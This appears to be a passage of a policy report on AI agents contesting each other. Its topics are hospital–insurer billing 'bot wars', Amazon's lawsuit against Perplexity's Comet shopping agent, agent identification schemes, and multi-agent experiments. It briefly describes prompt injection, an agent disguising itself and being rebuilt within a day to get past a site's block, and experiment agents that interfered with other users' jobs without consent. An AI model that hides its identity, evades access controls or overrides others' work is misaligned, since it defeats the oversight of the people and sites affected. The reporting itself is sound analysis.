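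The directive could also change the dispute over drivers' apps. It presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise, so a ban on GigU or Mystro might count as evidence of control. But drivers who became employees might lose some of their freedom to refuse trips, which would make the apps much less useful. They would also get a minimum wage and sick pay, which are probably worth more to most of them than help choosing a $10 trip over a $6 one.

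## What cheaper AI does to volume and cost: hospital billing and health insurance

American hospitals and health insurers are more evenly matched than ride-hailing companies and their drivers. Both sides are large organisations, and both have bought AI to dispute the same bills. Researchers have estimated what each round of a dispute costs them, so this is one of the few places where we can start to test the contest model's prediction that cheaper moves lead to more moves and little overall saving.

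### How an American medical bill gets paid

Most working-age Americans have private health insurance, usually through an employer. Older people have Medicare, a public programme, but many receive it through a private insurer under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage.

Before an expensive treatment, the doctor or hospital (the "provider") often has to ask the insurer to agree to pay, a step called *prior authorisation*. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary under its own rules and may ask for more documents or refuse. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that 99% of people in Medicare Advantage need authorisation for some services, most often costly ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Doctors and their staff spend an average of 12 hours a week on these requests, according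 to a medical association survey cited in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*.

After treatment, the provider sends the insurer a claim that describes the patient and the care in standard billing codes. For a hospital stay, the codes place the patient in a payment group, and the insurer usually pays a set amount for that group. Many groups have more than one level of severity. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can move the patient to a higher level and increase the payment. Paying a set amount per stay avoids disputes over individual items and tests, but it leads to disputes over how ill the patient was. Doctor visits are also billed by level, and levels 4 and 5 pay the most.

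If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient or provider can appeal to the insurer. People with private insurance can then ask an independent body to review the decision.

### Software at every step

Both sides now use AI at each of these stages.

| Stage | Provider's software | Insurer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Request for authorisation | Fills in the form and explains why the patient needs the care | Sorts requests by difficulty and advises reviewers |
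| Claim | Writes up the visit and searches the record for conditions to bill | Looks for codes that seem too high and may lower the payment |
| Appeal | Picks out refusals worth contesting and drafts the letter | Drafts explanations of the decision |

An ambient scribe is software that turns the conversation between doctor and patient into visit notes, which other software can then search for billable diagnoses. Patients have tools too. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes services, some of them free, that write an appeal from a patient's medical records and insurance documents.

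Many insurers and hospitals were already using or testing AI in 2024. In a survey of large insurers that year, 37% used it for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims, according to Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a summary of their January article in *Health Affairs*. Among 43 non-profit hospital organisations surveyed that autumn, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes, and 45% software that assigns billing codes by itself.

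### Half the cost, twice the reviews

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (April 2026) gives the most direct account of what happens when both sides automate. It cites estimates that each cycle of submitting and reviewing a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. It also describes a January workshop where several participants reported "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages about each request. One provider complained that the queue was growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions".

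The institute concludes that AI may make authorisation cheaper for individual organisations but hasn't reduced costs across the system. It has not yet found evidence that the average cost per claim falls once the price of the AI is included.

The saving can disappear if cheaper requests lead to more cycles. At the midpoints of those estimates, one cycle costs the two sides $70 in total. If AI halves that to $35 but each request takes two cycles instead of one, the total is still $70, not counting the software. The patient may also wait longer, unless the software also halves the length of each cycle.

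The workshop was closed, and its rules kept participants anonymous so that they could speak freely. They came from hospitals, insurers, technology firms, investors and federal agencies, so they had seen the systems at work, but outsiders cannot check their accounts or tell how common the bot wars are. There are no public statistics on the number of messages per request. The closest figures are for the number of requests, which rose in Medicare Advantage from 37 million in 2021 to nearly 50 million in 2023 and nearly 53 million in 2024. Enrollment growth explains part of the increase, and the figures end before many providers had the newest tools, so they cannot be used to confirm or rule out the bot wars.

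PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* relays a Reuters report that UnitedHealth, an insurer, expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, while HCA, a hospital company, expected to save about $400 million. These forecasts don't show whether AI lowers total costs. Some of the savings may come from work that nobody has to do any more, but an insurer also saves money when it pays hospitals less, and the hospitals lose that amount.

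### A diagnosis that tripled

The evidence on billing is more detailed, although most of it comes from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover more than 100 million people, published a study by its data analysts in March, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). The analysts used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to measure the share of patients billed at the higher levels in payment groups with several levels of severity. That share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

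The analysts then examined one diagnosis, anaemia caused by blood loss, among women giving birth. Severe cases often need a blood transfusion, which also appears on the claim, so the analysts could compare the diagnosis with the treatment. The table shows the share of maternity admissions with each.

| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
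|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Where the diagnosis grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The rise from 4% to 12.3% that news reports have mostly repeated happened only at hospitals the analysts picked because the diagnosis had grown quickly there. Those hospitals started at about half the rate of the others and may have been missing real cases. Catching up would explain about half of their increase, but not why they then went so far past the other hospitals. Transfusion rates, which Wennberg and colleagues call relatively flat, rose by about half at these hospitals, from a very low base, while the diagnosis rate tripled.

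One Blue Cross insurer also audited patients' records at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, some of the fastest growth in the country. The insurer's reviewers, who included its own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the cases they checked met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, under 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition, and nearly all of the increase was unjustified. This is the study's strongest evidence of overbilling because reviewers read the records, but it covers one extreme case and the insurer had money at stake.

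In September the association published a larger estimate, that billing for more severe illness had added $942 million to its members' hospital costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). About $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%.

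The $942 million total comes to less than $10 per insured person over two years. It leaves out care outside hospital, for which the association's earlier estimate was much higher. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), from a professional body for healthcare finance staff, reports that this March research put the extra cost at $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The periods overlap, so these figures can't be added to the $942 million.

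### Is it AI, and is it wrong?

Hospitals say better records capture illness that was always there. Shawn Stack of HFMA points out that doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. LaPointe (2026) reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling billing software say it corrects years of under-documentation.

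Cheryl Ericson, a coding specialist, makes a similar argument in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. The official coding rules allow a secondary diagnosis if the condition needed evaluation, monitoring or extra nursing, even without a transfusion. But Ericson concedes that some consultants have "pushed the boundaries" with this diagnosis and that some hospitals may report it too often.

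The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) adds that hospital patients are getting sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler treatments have moved out of hospital. A standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. This may explain some of the slow general rise in severity, but it does much less to explain why anaemia among new mothers would triple at some hospitals in three years and barely change at others.

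The claims data don't show whether AI caused the change, because a claim doesn't record who or what suggested a diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from the timing, the kinds of diagnosis involved and companies' announcements that hospitals were adopting it. They also cite studies that found hospitals billing for increasingly severe illness between 2012 and 2019, before today's tools existed. Some of the recent increase would therefore probably have happened without AI, so the $942 million is better read as the cost of the whole increase in billed severity than as the cost of AI.

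Hospitals known to have adopted the tools provide more direct evidence. The Peterson institute describes a hospital group that introduced an ambient scribe and then billed 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits by returning patients. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. The figure comes from a report promoting the scribe's maker, which has a reason to advertise higher revenue. It still counts against the argument that the tools mainly save time, since the institute puts the time saved at only about two hours per doctor a year.

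A separate study by Trilliant Health, also described by HFMA, followed six large hospitals and health systems that had announced they were using scribes. The share of higher-paying visits rose at all six between 2018 and 2024, by differing amounts. Trilliant's researchers thought fraud was unlikely to explain this, because it would have required some kind of conspiracy across unrelated organisations. But such visits had been growing more common for a decade, so separating the software's effect from the trend would require a comparison with similar hospitals that adopted scribes later.

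Hospitals and insurers could both be partly right. Suppose the payment for severe cases was based on what those patients cost when doctors recorded only the obvious ones. If software then finds many milder cases that qualify, the average patient at that level costs less to treat, but the insurer pays the same amount for each. Spending rises even if every new diagnosis is accurate. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher quoted by HFMA, thinks the truth is probably "somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care.

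The American Hospital Association notes that insurers also gain from recording more illness, because Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members. It cites an official estimate that this practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. The consultancy PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans (AJMC, 2026), and they ranked AI billing first among new pressures on costs for 2027. But Kim (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* that labour and supplies still account for more of the increase than AI billing does.

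### Insurers downgrade the claims

Some insurers have responded with software that automatically pays claims at a lower level than the provider billed, a practice called *downcoding*. They may compare a doctor's billing with that of other doctors who have similar patients, or look for high codes that don't seem to match the notes. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often lower payments without reading the medical record, then reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. The reduction may be too small to be worth appealing.

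Nobody yet knows how much downcoding saves. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn their downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny by state regulators.

The Peterson institute warns that payment cuts could do the most harm to providers that never bought the AI. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients, half of them severe cases, and an insurer pays $15,000 for a severe case and $10,000 for any other. Each hospital receives $1.25 million. One then buys software and bills 60 patients as severe, which raises its income to $1.3 million. To get its total spending back to $2.5 million, the insurer cuts all payments by about 2%. The hospital with the software still receives more than it did at first, about $1.275 million, while the other falls to about $1.225 million even though its billing hasn't changed.

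The second hospital now has a strong reason to buy the software too. If it does, and the insurer cuts payments again, both hospitals end up back at $1.25 million, minus what they paid for the software. This is the same trap as in the contest over invoices, except that here the insurer's payment cuts leave a hospital without the software worse off.

Federal data suggest that providers without these tools are more often small, rural or independent. They may find it harder to appeal because they have fewer staff and less detailed notes. The institute presents the harm to them as a risk, and no study has measured it. The harm should be smaller where an insurer targets only providers whose billing has suddenly risen, and larger where it cuts payments to all providers.

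In the 2026 legislative session, Missouri and Indiana lawmakers introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI. Such laws could protect honest providers from algorithms that downcode claims without using their records. But the laws would not change the reward for billing more severe illness, and insurers that can't resist the higher bills can raise premiums instead.

State laws also have limited reach. Most workers with insurance through their job are in plans their employer funds itself, and KFF says federal law would probably override state rules on AI in claims review for those plans. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state AI laws, though it would keep general consumer protections.

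### When patients appeal

Patients and hospitals both want the insurer to approve treatment, but their interests can conflict over the bill. A patient who pays 20% of the bill would pay $1,000 more if the hospital in the earlier example billed for a severe case instead of an ordinary one. The hospital's agent can therefore help a patient get treatment and later increase what the patient owes for it.

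AI has the best chance of helping patients in appeals, because few people appeal and most appeals succeed. In 2023, patients and providers appealed about 12% of refused requests in Medicare Advantage, and insurers partly or fully reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals, according to figures relayed by the American Hospital Association (2025). KFF found similar rates for 2024, when insurers refused 4.1 million requests, people appealed 11.5% of them, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded.

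This doesn't mean that four in five refusals are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and a refusal may be reasonable until the provider sends a missing document. The 2024 figures show that insurers later reversed at least 9% of all their refusals. The true share of mistakes could be much higher, because nobody appealed 88% of the refusals.

Suppose AI letters raised the appeal rate to half of all refusals, and only half of the additional appeals succeeded. On the 2024 numbers, there would be about 1.6 million more appeals, and 790,000 more patients would get approval. If each appeal cost the two sides a combined $70, as an ordinary review does, the extra work would cost about $110 million, or $140 for every refusal reversed. The real cost is probably higher because appeals take more of a doctor's time, and the figure leaves out the treatment itself.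 Still, the increase could be well worth paying for, and it differs from a bot war because the extra appeals change who gets care.

There are no public figures on how many appeals AI has written or whether those appeals succeed more often. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey in which 21% of privately insured adults reported a refusal in their family in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. That appeal rate is much higher than in Medicare Advantage, but the survey relies on people's memories and covers different insurance, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

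Mello and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce the number of disputes by automatically approving clearly allowable requests, helping providers send complete ones, and making appeals easier. Automatic approval could save a lot of work, since Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

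They also describe how AI could make old mistakes permanent. Some tools use an insurer's past decisions to predict which appeals will succeed. If an insurer has always refused to give way on a certain drug, the tool recommends against appealing, and the insurer learns that it can refuse without consequence. Its refusals are then recorded as if they were correct, and later tools are trained on those records. An insurer could therefore benefit from having been stubborn in the past, even if it was wrong.

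Many insurers must have a medical professional check each refusal, but Mello and colleagues worry that reviewers who start from an AI summary will already have an answer in mind. In complex cases, they want insurers to confirm that no AI has prepared the summary or recommended refusal, even if this saves less time. They also want insurers to publish more about their tools and results, because there is little evidence on how well the tools work.

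### Which remedies would end the argument?

The Peterson institute's workshop suggested that insurers publish their medical rules in a form that software can read, so that providers know what an insurer will approve before they ask. In its example, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the guideline supports 12. Using the software, the doctor learns during the visit that 12 can go ahead immediately and what they must show to get more, rather than receiving a refusal days later. The company Optum reported 68% fewer refusals for missing information and 88% fewer appeals in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, though these are the company's own results from one hospital system.

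From January 2027, federal rules require Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to let providers' software look up what needs authorisation and receive decisions electronically. This should help with requests that fail because of paperwork, but it will help less when the doctor and insurer disagree on medical grounds, or when insurers differ on what needs authorisation. Four large insurers together require authorisation for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of them. Publishing the rules also makes it easier for software to write every request to fit them, so insurers would still need to check some requests against the patient's record.

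Disclosing AI coding would mainly help researchers and regulators. If claims recorded which diagnoses AI had suggested and whether a doctor confirmed them, researchers and regulators could compare those diagnoses with others and find out how many are correct. Recording only that a hospital uses AI would soon be of little use, because most hospitals may use it.

Changing the prices would go further, and the workshop's participants generally supported it. An insurer could pay less for severe cases to reflect the milder patients now classed as severe, which would reduce the reward for finding one more diagnosis. But as the example of the two hospitals shows, a general cut takes money from providers that haven't changed their billing. Cutting prices only for providers with a sudden increase in severe cases would avoid this, but it could penalise a hospital that has started to treat sicker patients.

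Wennberg and colleagues want severity payments to depend more closely on clinical signs and treatment. Clinical signs, such as a blood test result, are the safer choice, because a hospital that could bill for anaemia only after a transfusion would have a financial reason to give transfusions that patients didn't need.

For prior authorisation, some participants proposed letting providers skip review in return for a lower price. This would remove the disputes over approval, including those handled by software, and save both sides the cost. The discount would be hard to agree on. Prior authorisation may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, so an insurer could demand a similar discount, and the offer would appeal most to doctors who expected the insurer to refuse many of their requests.

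In a six-state trial called WISeR, the federal government is testing AI-assisted authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare, which has used very little prior authorisation until now. Bair argues in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the government should explain what the algorithms do and measure what happens to patients. If it also published the number of exchanges per request and their cost to each side, researchers could compare the six states with the rest and find out how quickly providers' software responds to the government's.

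## Whether agents can be identified and held to rules: AI shopping agents

When a hospital and an insurer use software to argue with each other, each knows who sent the message, but a shop may not know that an AI agent is using a customer's account. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep one such agent, made by the startup Perplexity, out of its store.

### How an agent shops in somebody's account

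Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to buy a phone charger. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which work out where to click and send back instructions. The browser carries them out, and the cycle repeats until the charger is bought. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in its account of the case that only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. To Amazon, the visitor looks like the customer at their usual computer.

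Comet also identifies itself to websites as Google Chrome, which Amazon calls a disguise. The Brave browser does the same, largely because websites work better with browsers they recognise. But Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon detect when the assistant was operating.

Amazon has several reasons for wanting that label. It earns money from sponsored products, and SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that targeted advertising doesn't work if no human sees it. Amazon's lawyer gave other reasons in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), writing that Comet might not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The lawyer also cited reports that Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent mistakes them for its user's. A label could also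 help with fraud checks, which may otherwise flag a customer's agent as a thief.

The security and fraud concerns are good reasons to label agents, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask the customer to confirm an unusual order. The loss of advertising is a reason to keep out all agents, including labelled ones.

Customers may not want their agents singled out, because a shop that can recognise an agent can refuse it, charge it more or show it different products. Chen and colleagues found that many sites already refuse agents that declare themselves. Perplexity says that its assistant only does what the customer asks. In its appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

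Customers don't have to tell a shop that a friend helped them choose, so it isn't obvious why they should have to declare an agent. One difference is that an agent may send screenshots of the customer's account to another company's servers, which a friend usually wouldn't do.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to Kaba's letter, the dispute goes back to November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might struggle to return what they had bought. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store.

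Amazon noticed Comet's assistant on its marketplace in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent its lawyer's letter on 31 October, and sued on 4 November.

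This account comes from Amazon, which wanted to show that Perplexity knew it had no permission. Still, it suggests why Amazon went to court instead of continuing to try to block the agent. Amazon had to pay engineers to trace the agent and build each barrier, and this one lasted less than a day.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that customers could not give permission on Amazon's behalf, but called the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The order never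 took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the order. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool. They therefore asked which person had used it to enter Amazon's system. Perplexity's servers had exchanged messages only with the customer's computer, and the customer's browser had contacted Amazon, so the customer had accessed the site. Since Perplexity probably hadn't accessed it, the judges didn't need to decide whether the company had permission.

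They also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for using an AI browser. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak and abstract. For example, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best product.

The result depended on how Perplexity had built Comet. In an earlier case, Facebook won against Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit left open whether an AI company would be liable if its servers contacted the shop directly, or if it had more control over what its agent did. Developers therefore have a legal reason to work through the customer's computer. This design is also the hardest for a shop to detect, because requests from a company's servers are easier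 to tell apart from a customer's own.

The ruling was about a temporary order, so it didn't end the case. On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the judges misunderstood how the assistant works, the question of who accessed the site could reopen.

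Amazon had started blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse, the evening before. Amazon told Muse's users in a popup that unauthorised agents broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

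### What a contract can do

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That footnote may matter more than the ruling. LinkedIn lost a similar appeal against hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, under the hacking law. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

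Perplexity's position differs from hiQ's because customers use its tool. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, Perplexity may escape liability while its customers become more exposed to it. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses this problem in comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a blog post by the lawyer McCarthy (2026). Amazon would probably rather not sue its own shoppers, but it could suspend their accounts.

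Goldman sees a risk in letting every website ban agents through its terms, because people could break a contract without realising it unless they checked the rules of each site they visited. Websites do need some power to refuse visitors, if only to protect themselves from attacks, but Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

### Proving which agent is calling

Courts and contracts can't hold agents to rules if a shop can't tell one agent from another. Browsers and agents now mostly identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string. Anyone can copy this string, so an agent can falsely identify itself as Chrome, and a thief's bot can claim to be a respectable company's agent.

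A *signed request* is much harder to fake. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google have proposed a method of signing requests called Web Bot Auth, which builds on an existing internet standard for signing web messages. An agent's developer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The shop looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Somebody who copied the signature couldn't use it at another shop, or at the same shop after it had expired.

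A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request had access to the developer's key. It doesn't show that the agent is safe or whom it is shopping for, and a developer who wants to hide an agent can leave out the signature. Signing is also awkward for a product like Comet, because a private key copied onto every customer's computer wouldn't stay private for long. Perplexity would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each browser a key that soon expired.

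An *agent identifier* makes it possible to hold somebody responsible for what an agent does. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need shared systems, much as the internet relies on HTTPS for secure connections. Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a legal identity, and certification would let somebody vouch for how an agent behaves. They also propose ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

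Suppose an agent with the identifier 4471 orders ten phone chargers instead of one. The shop reports 4471 to the organisation that issued the identifier, which can look up the customer and the developer, so the shop doesn't need to know who owns the agent. Both need to be on record because the customer may have typed the wrong number or the agent may have misread the page. If the identifier were linked only to the customer, the shop could find out whom to bill, but the customer would have to pay for the developer's mistakes.

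A *payment credential* records what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such credentials. A customer who won't be present for the purchase signs an instruction in advance, such as "running shoes, size 42, up to $100, by Friday". When the agent finds a pair, it creates a record of the exact item and price. A customer who is present signs that record instead. The bank or card network receives a separate message that an agent was involved.

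These records would help with some of the disputes that refund rules for human payers don't anticipate. If the agent spends $140, the bank can see that the customer never agreed to spend that much. The credential is much less useful if the agent pays $95 to a fake shop, because it proves that the customer agreed to spend that much on shoes but doesn't show whether the shop is real.

### Why would an agent identify itself?

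All this assumes that the people who deploy agents will want them to be recognised. Amazon's letter presents openness as the start of a conversation between shops and AI companies, but Amazon also says that shops may decide whether to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's.

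Suppose using an agent is worth $10 more to a customer than shopping by hand. If the agent hides that it is an agent, the shop catches it one time in five, and the customer then loses the $10 benefit and has $5 worth of trouble with a suspended account. Hiding is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or $7 on average.

The shop makes $2 on the goods, plus $3 from advertising if the customer shops by hand. When it blocks an agent, 60% of customers come back and shop by hand, so each block earns an average of 0.6 × 5, or $3. The shop also spends $1 on extra security checks for each hidden agent, which it can skip for agents that identify themselves. It therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 − 1, or $1.20, from each hidden agent.

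| What happens | Customer's gain | Shop's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hides | $7 | $1.20 |
| Agent identifies itself and the shop treats it like a person | $10 | $2 |
| Agent identifies itself and the shop blocks it | $0 | $3 |

The customer and the shop are both better off when the agent identifies itself and the shop treats it equally than when the agent hides. But once the agent identifies itself, the shop can earn another dollar by blocking it. Customers who expect this will prefer an agent that hides, which leaves the shop with $1.20. Disclosure is worthwhile only if the shop makes a commitment to equal treatment that it can't reverse.

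The commitment could include a small fee. If the shop charged identified agents $2, the customer would still gain $8, more than by hiding, and the shop would earn $4, more than by blocking. If the fee were above $3, agents would go back to hiding. The shop would still have to commit to a maximum fee, since it could otherwise raise the fee after agents had started to identify themselves.

Better detection could make an agreement less likely. If the shop caught more than two thirds of hidden agents, the customer would do better shopping by hand than hiding an agent. The shop could then block every agent and earn $3, and would have no reason to promise anything. Perplexity's ability to get past Amazon's barrier may therefore be part of Amazon's reason to negotiate.

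A shop with no advertising income has less reason to block agents. In the example, it would earn $2 by serving an identified agent and only $1.20 by blocking it. This suggests that small shops will welcome agents before Amazon does, but advertising isn't the only factor. Etsy also sells ads, yet in September 2025 it became the first marketplace to let people buy its sellers' goods inside ChatGPT. Amazon hasn't ruled out such deals. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors that shopping with AI agents is currently "not good" for customers, but that the company is talking to the companies that build them.

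Under the ChatGPT arrangement, sellers paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. This gave OpenAI a reason to cooperate with shops, but also a financial interest in which shop the customer chose. An agent that accurately identifies itself to shops can still fail to act in its user's best interests.

A card network could make the shop's promise harder to break by requiring shops to accept identified agents as a condition of using its system. A law could also require shops to accept them. Senator Warner's draft bill would require this of large platforms, which the example suggests are the least likely to agree on their own.

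### Early adoption and what identification reveals

Some of these systems are already in use. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. That October, Visa announced a protocol that uses the same kind of signature to help shops recognise agents that are there to buy. More than 60 organisations backed Google's payment protocol when it was announced. Amazon's cloud business has offered a tool that helps other companies' agents identify themselves by signing their requests, although Amazon's store turns agents away. It's hard to tell from lists of supporters how many purchases use these systems, and shops don't have to let in agents that adopt them.

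Identifying agents also creates privacy risks. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records and learn that the person who bought running shoes from one also bought heart medicine from another. Using a different identifier for each shop would prevent this, as long as the issuer didn't reveal which identifiers belonged to the same agent. Payment credentials can also reveal too much. The bank needs to know about a $100 spending limit, but a shop that could see it would have little reason to offer the shoes for $80.

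A cryptographic method called a blind signature can hide even more. It lets an issuer approve a token without seeing what the token will look like when the agent uses it. The shop learns that somebody trustworthy approved the agent, but the shop and the issuer can't work out, even together, which customer it belongs to. This suits comparing prices or reading the news, but it is much less suitable for a large purchase, because nobody can trace the token back to a responsible person if something goes wrong. A sensible rule might therefore require more identification for purchases than for browsing.

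In the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws in the lawsuit would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Requiring agents to identify themselves could have a similar effect. A researcher checking whether a shop charges some customers more would learn little if the shop could recognise the researcher's agent and show it the normal price.

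Whoever issues identities also gains power over which agents can do business. Web Bot Auth lets any developer publish a key, so in principle no developer needs permission. But a small shop can't investigate thousands of developers, so it will probably rely on a list of trusted agents from a company such as Cloudflare or Visa. If an agent isn't on that list, most shops might refuse it even if it can prove who made it. The company that kept the list would then be in a position much like Google's in ad blocking, especially if it also sold its own agent.

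Several independent issuers, public criteria and a right to appeal would help. The hardest case is a person who runs a free AI model on a home computer. Such an agent may be the most loyal kind because no company stands between it and its user, but that also means no company can vouch for it. The issuer could instead vouch for the person and make them responsible for whatever the agent does. That would keep home-made agents in the market, but only for people willing to take on a legal risk that customers of a large company could leave to the company.

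## What human overseers can still see and stop: experiments with interacting AI agents

A shop can use an identifier to find out whose agent ordered too many phone chargers. Identifiers help much less when every agent did what its principal asked and the result was still bad. Several experiments published in 2026 produced such results. In those experiments, researchers could see every agent's record, which no principal can do in a real contest.

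### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of simulated users who shared a resource too small for all of them. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In the others, users wanted urgent appointments at a full clinic, a group order or booking, or a software change accepted before a deadline. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user.

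Teams did worse in every setting, even when their agents could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Setting and measure | One agent for all (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software deadline: share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
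| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others paid less. The single agent honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

In the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually had a higher group score, so an overseer who looked only at that score would have approved of it.

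Missing information explains only part of the problem. In the harder version of the clinic, where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run for 80% of the urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams failed. In the group orders, somebody sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent could see the message when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them. The requester's log would have shown that the message was delivered, with no sign of trouble.

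These results measure how hard it is for separate agents to coordinate, but don't show that people should share a single agent. The users' wishes clashed only mildly and left room for compromise, whereas no patient would accept the insurer's agent as their own. The main scores also measured the group's total, which can rise while one user loses.

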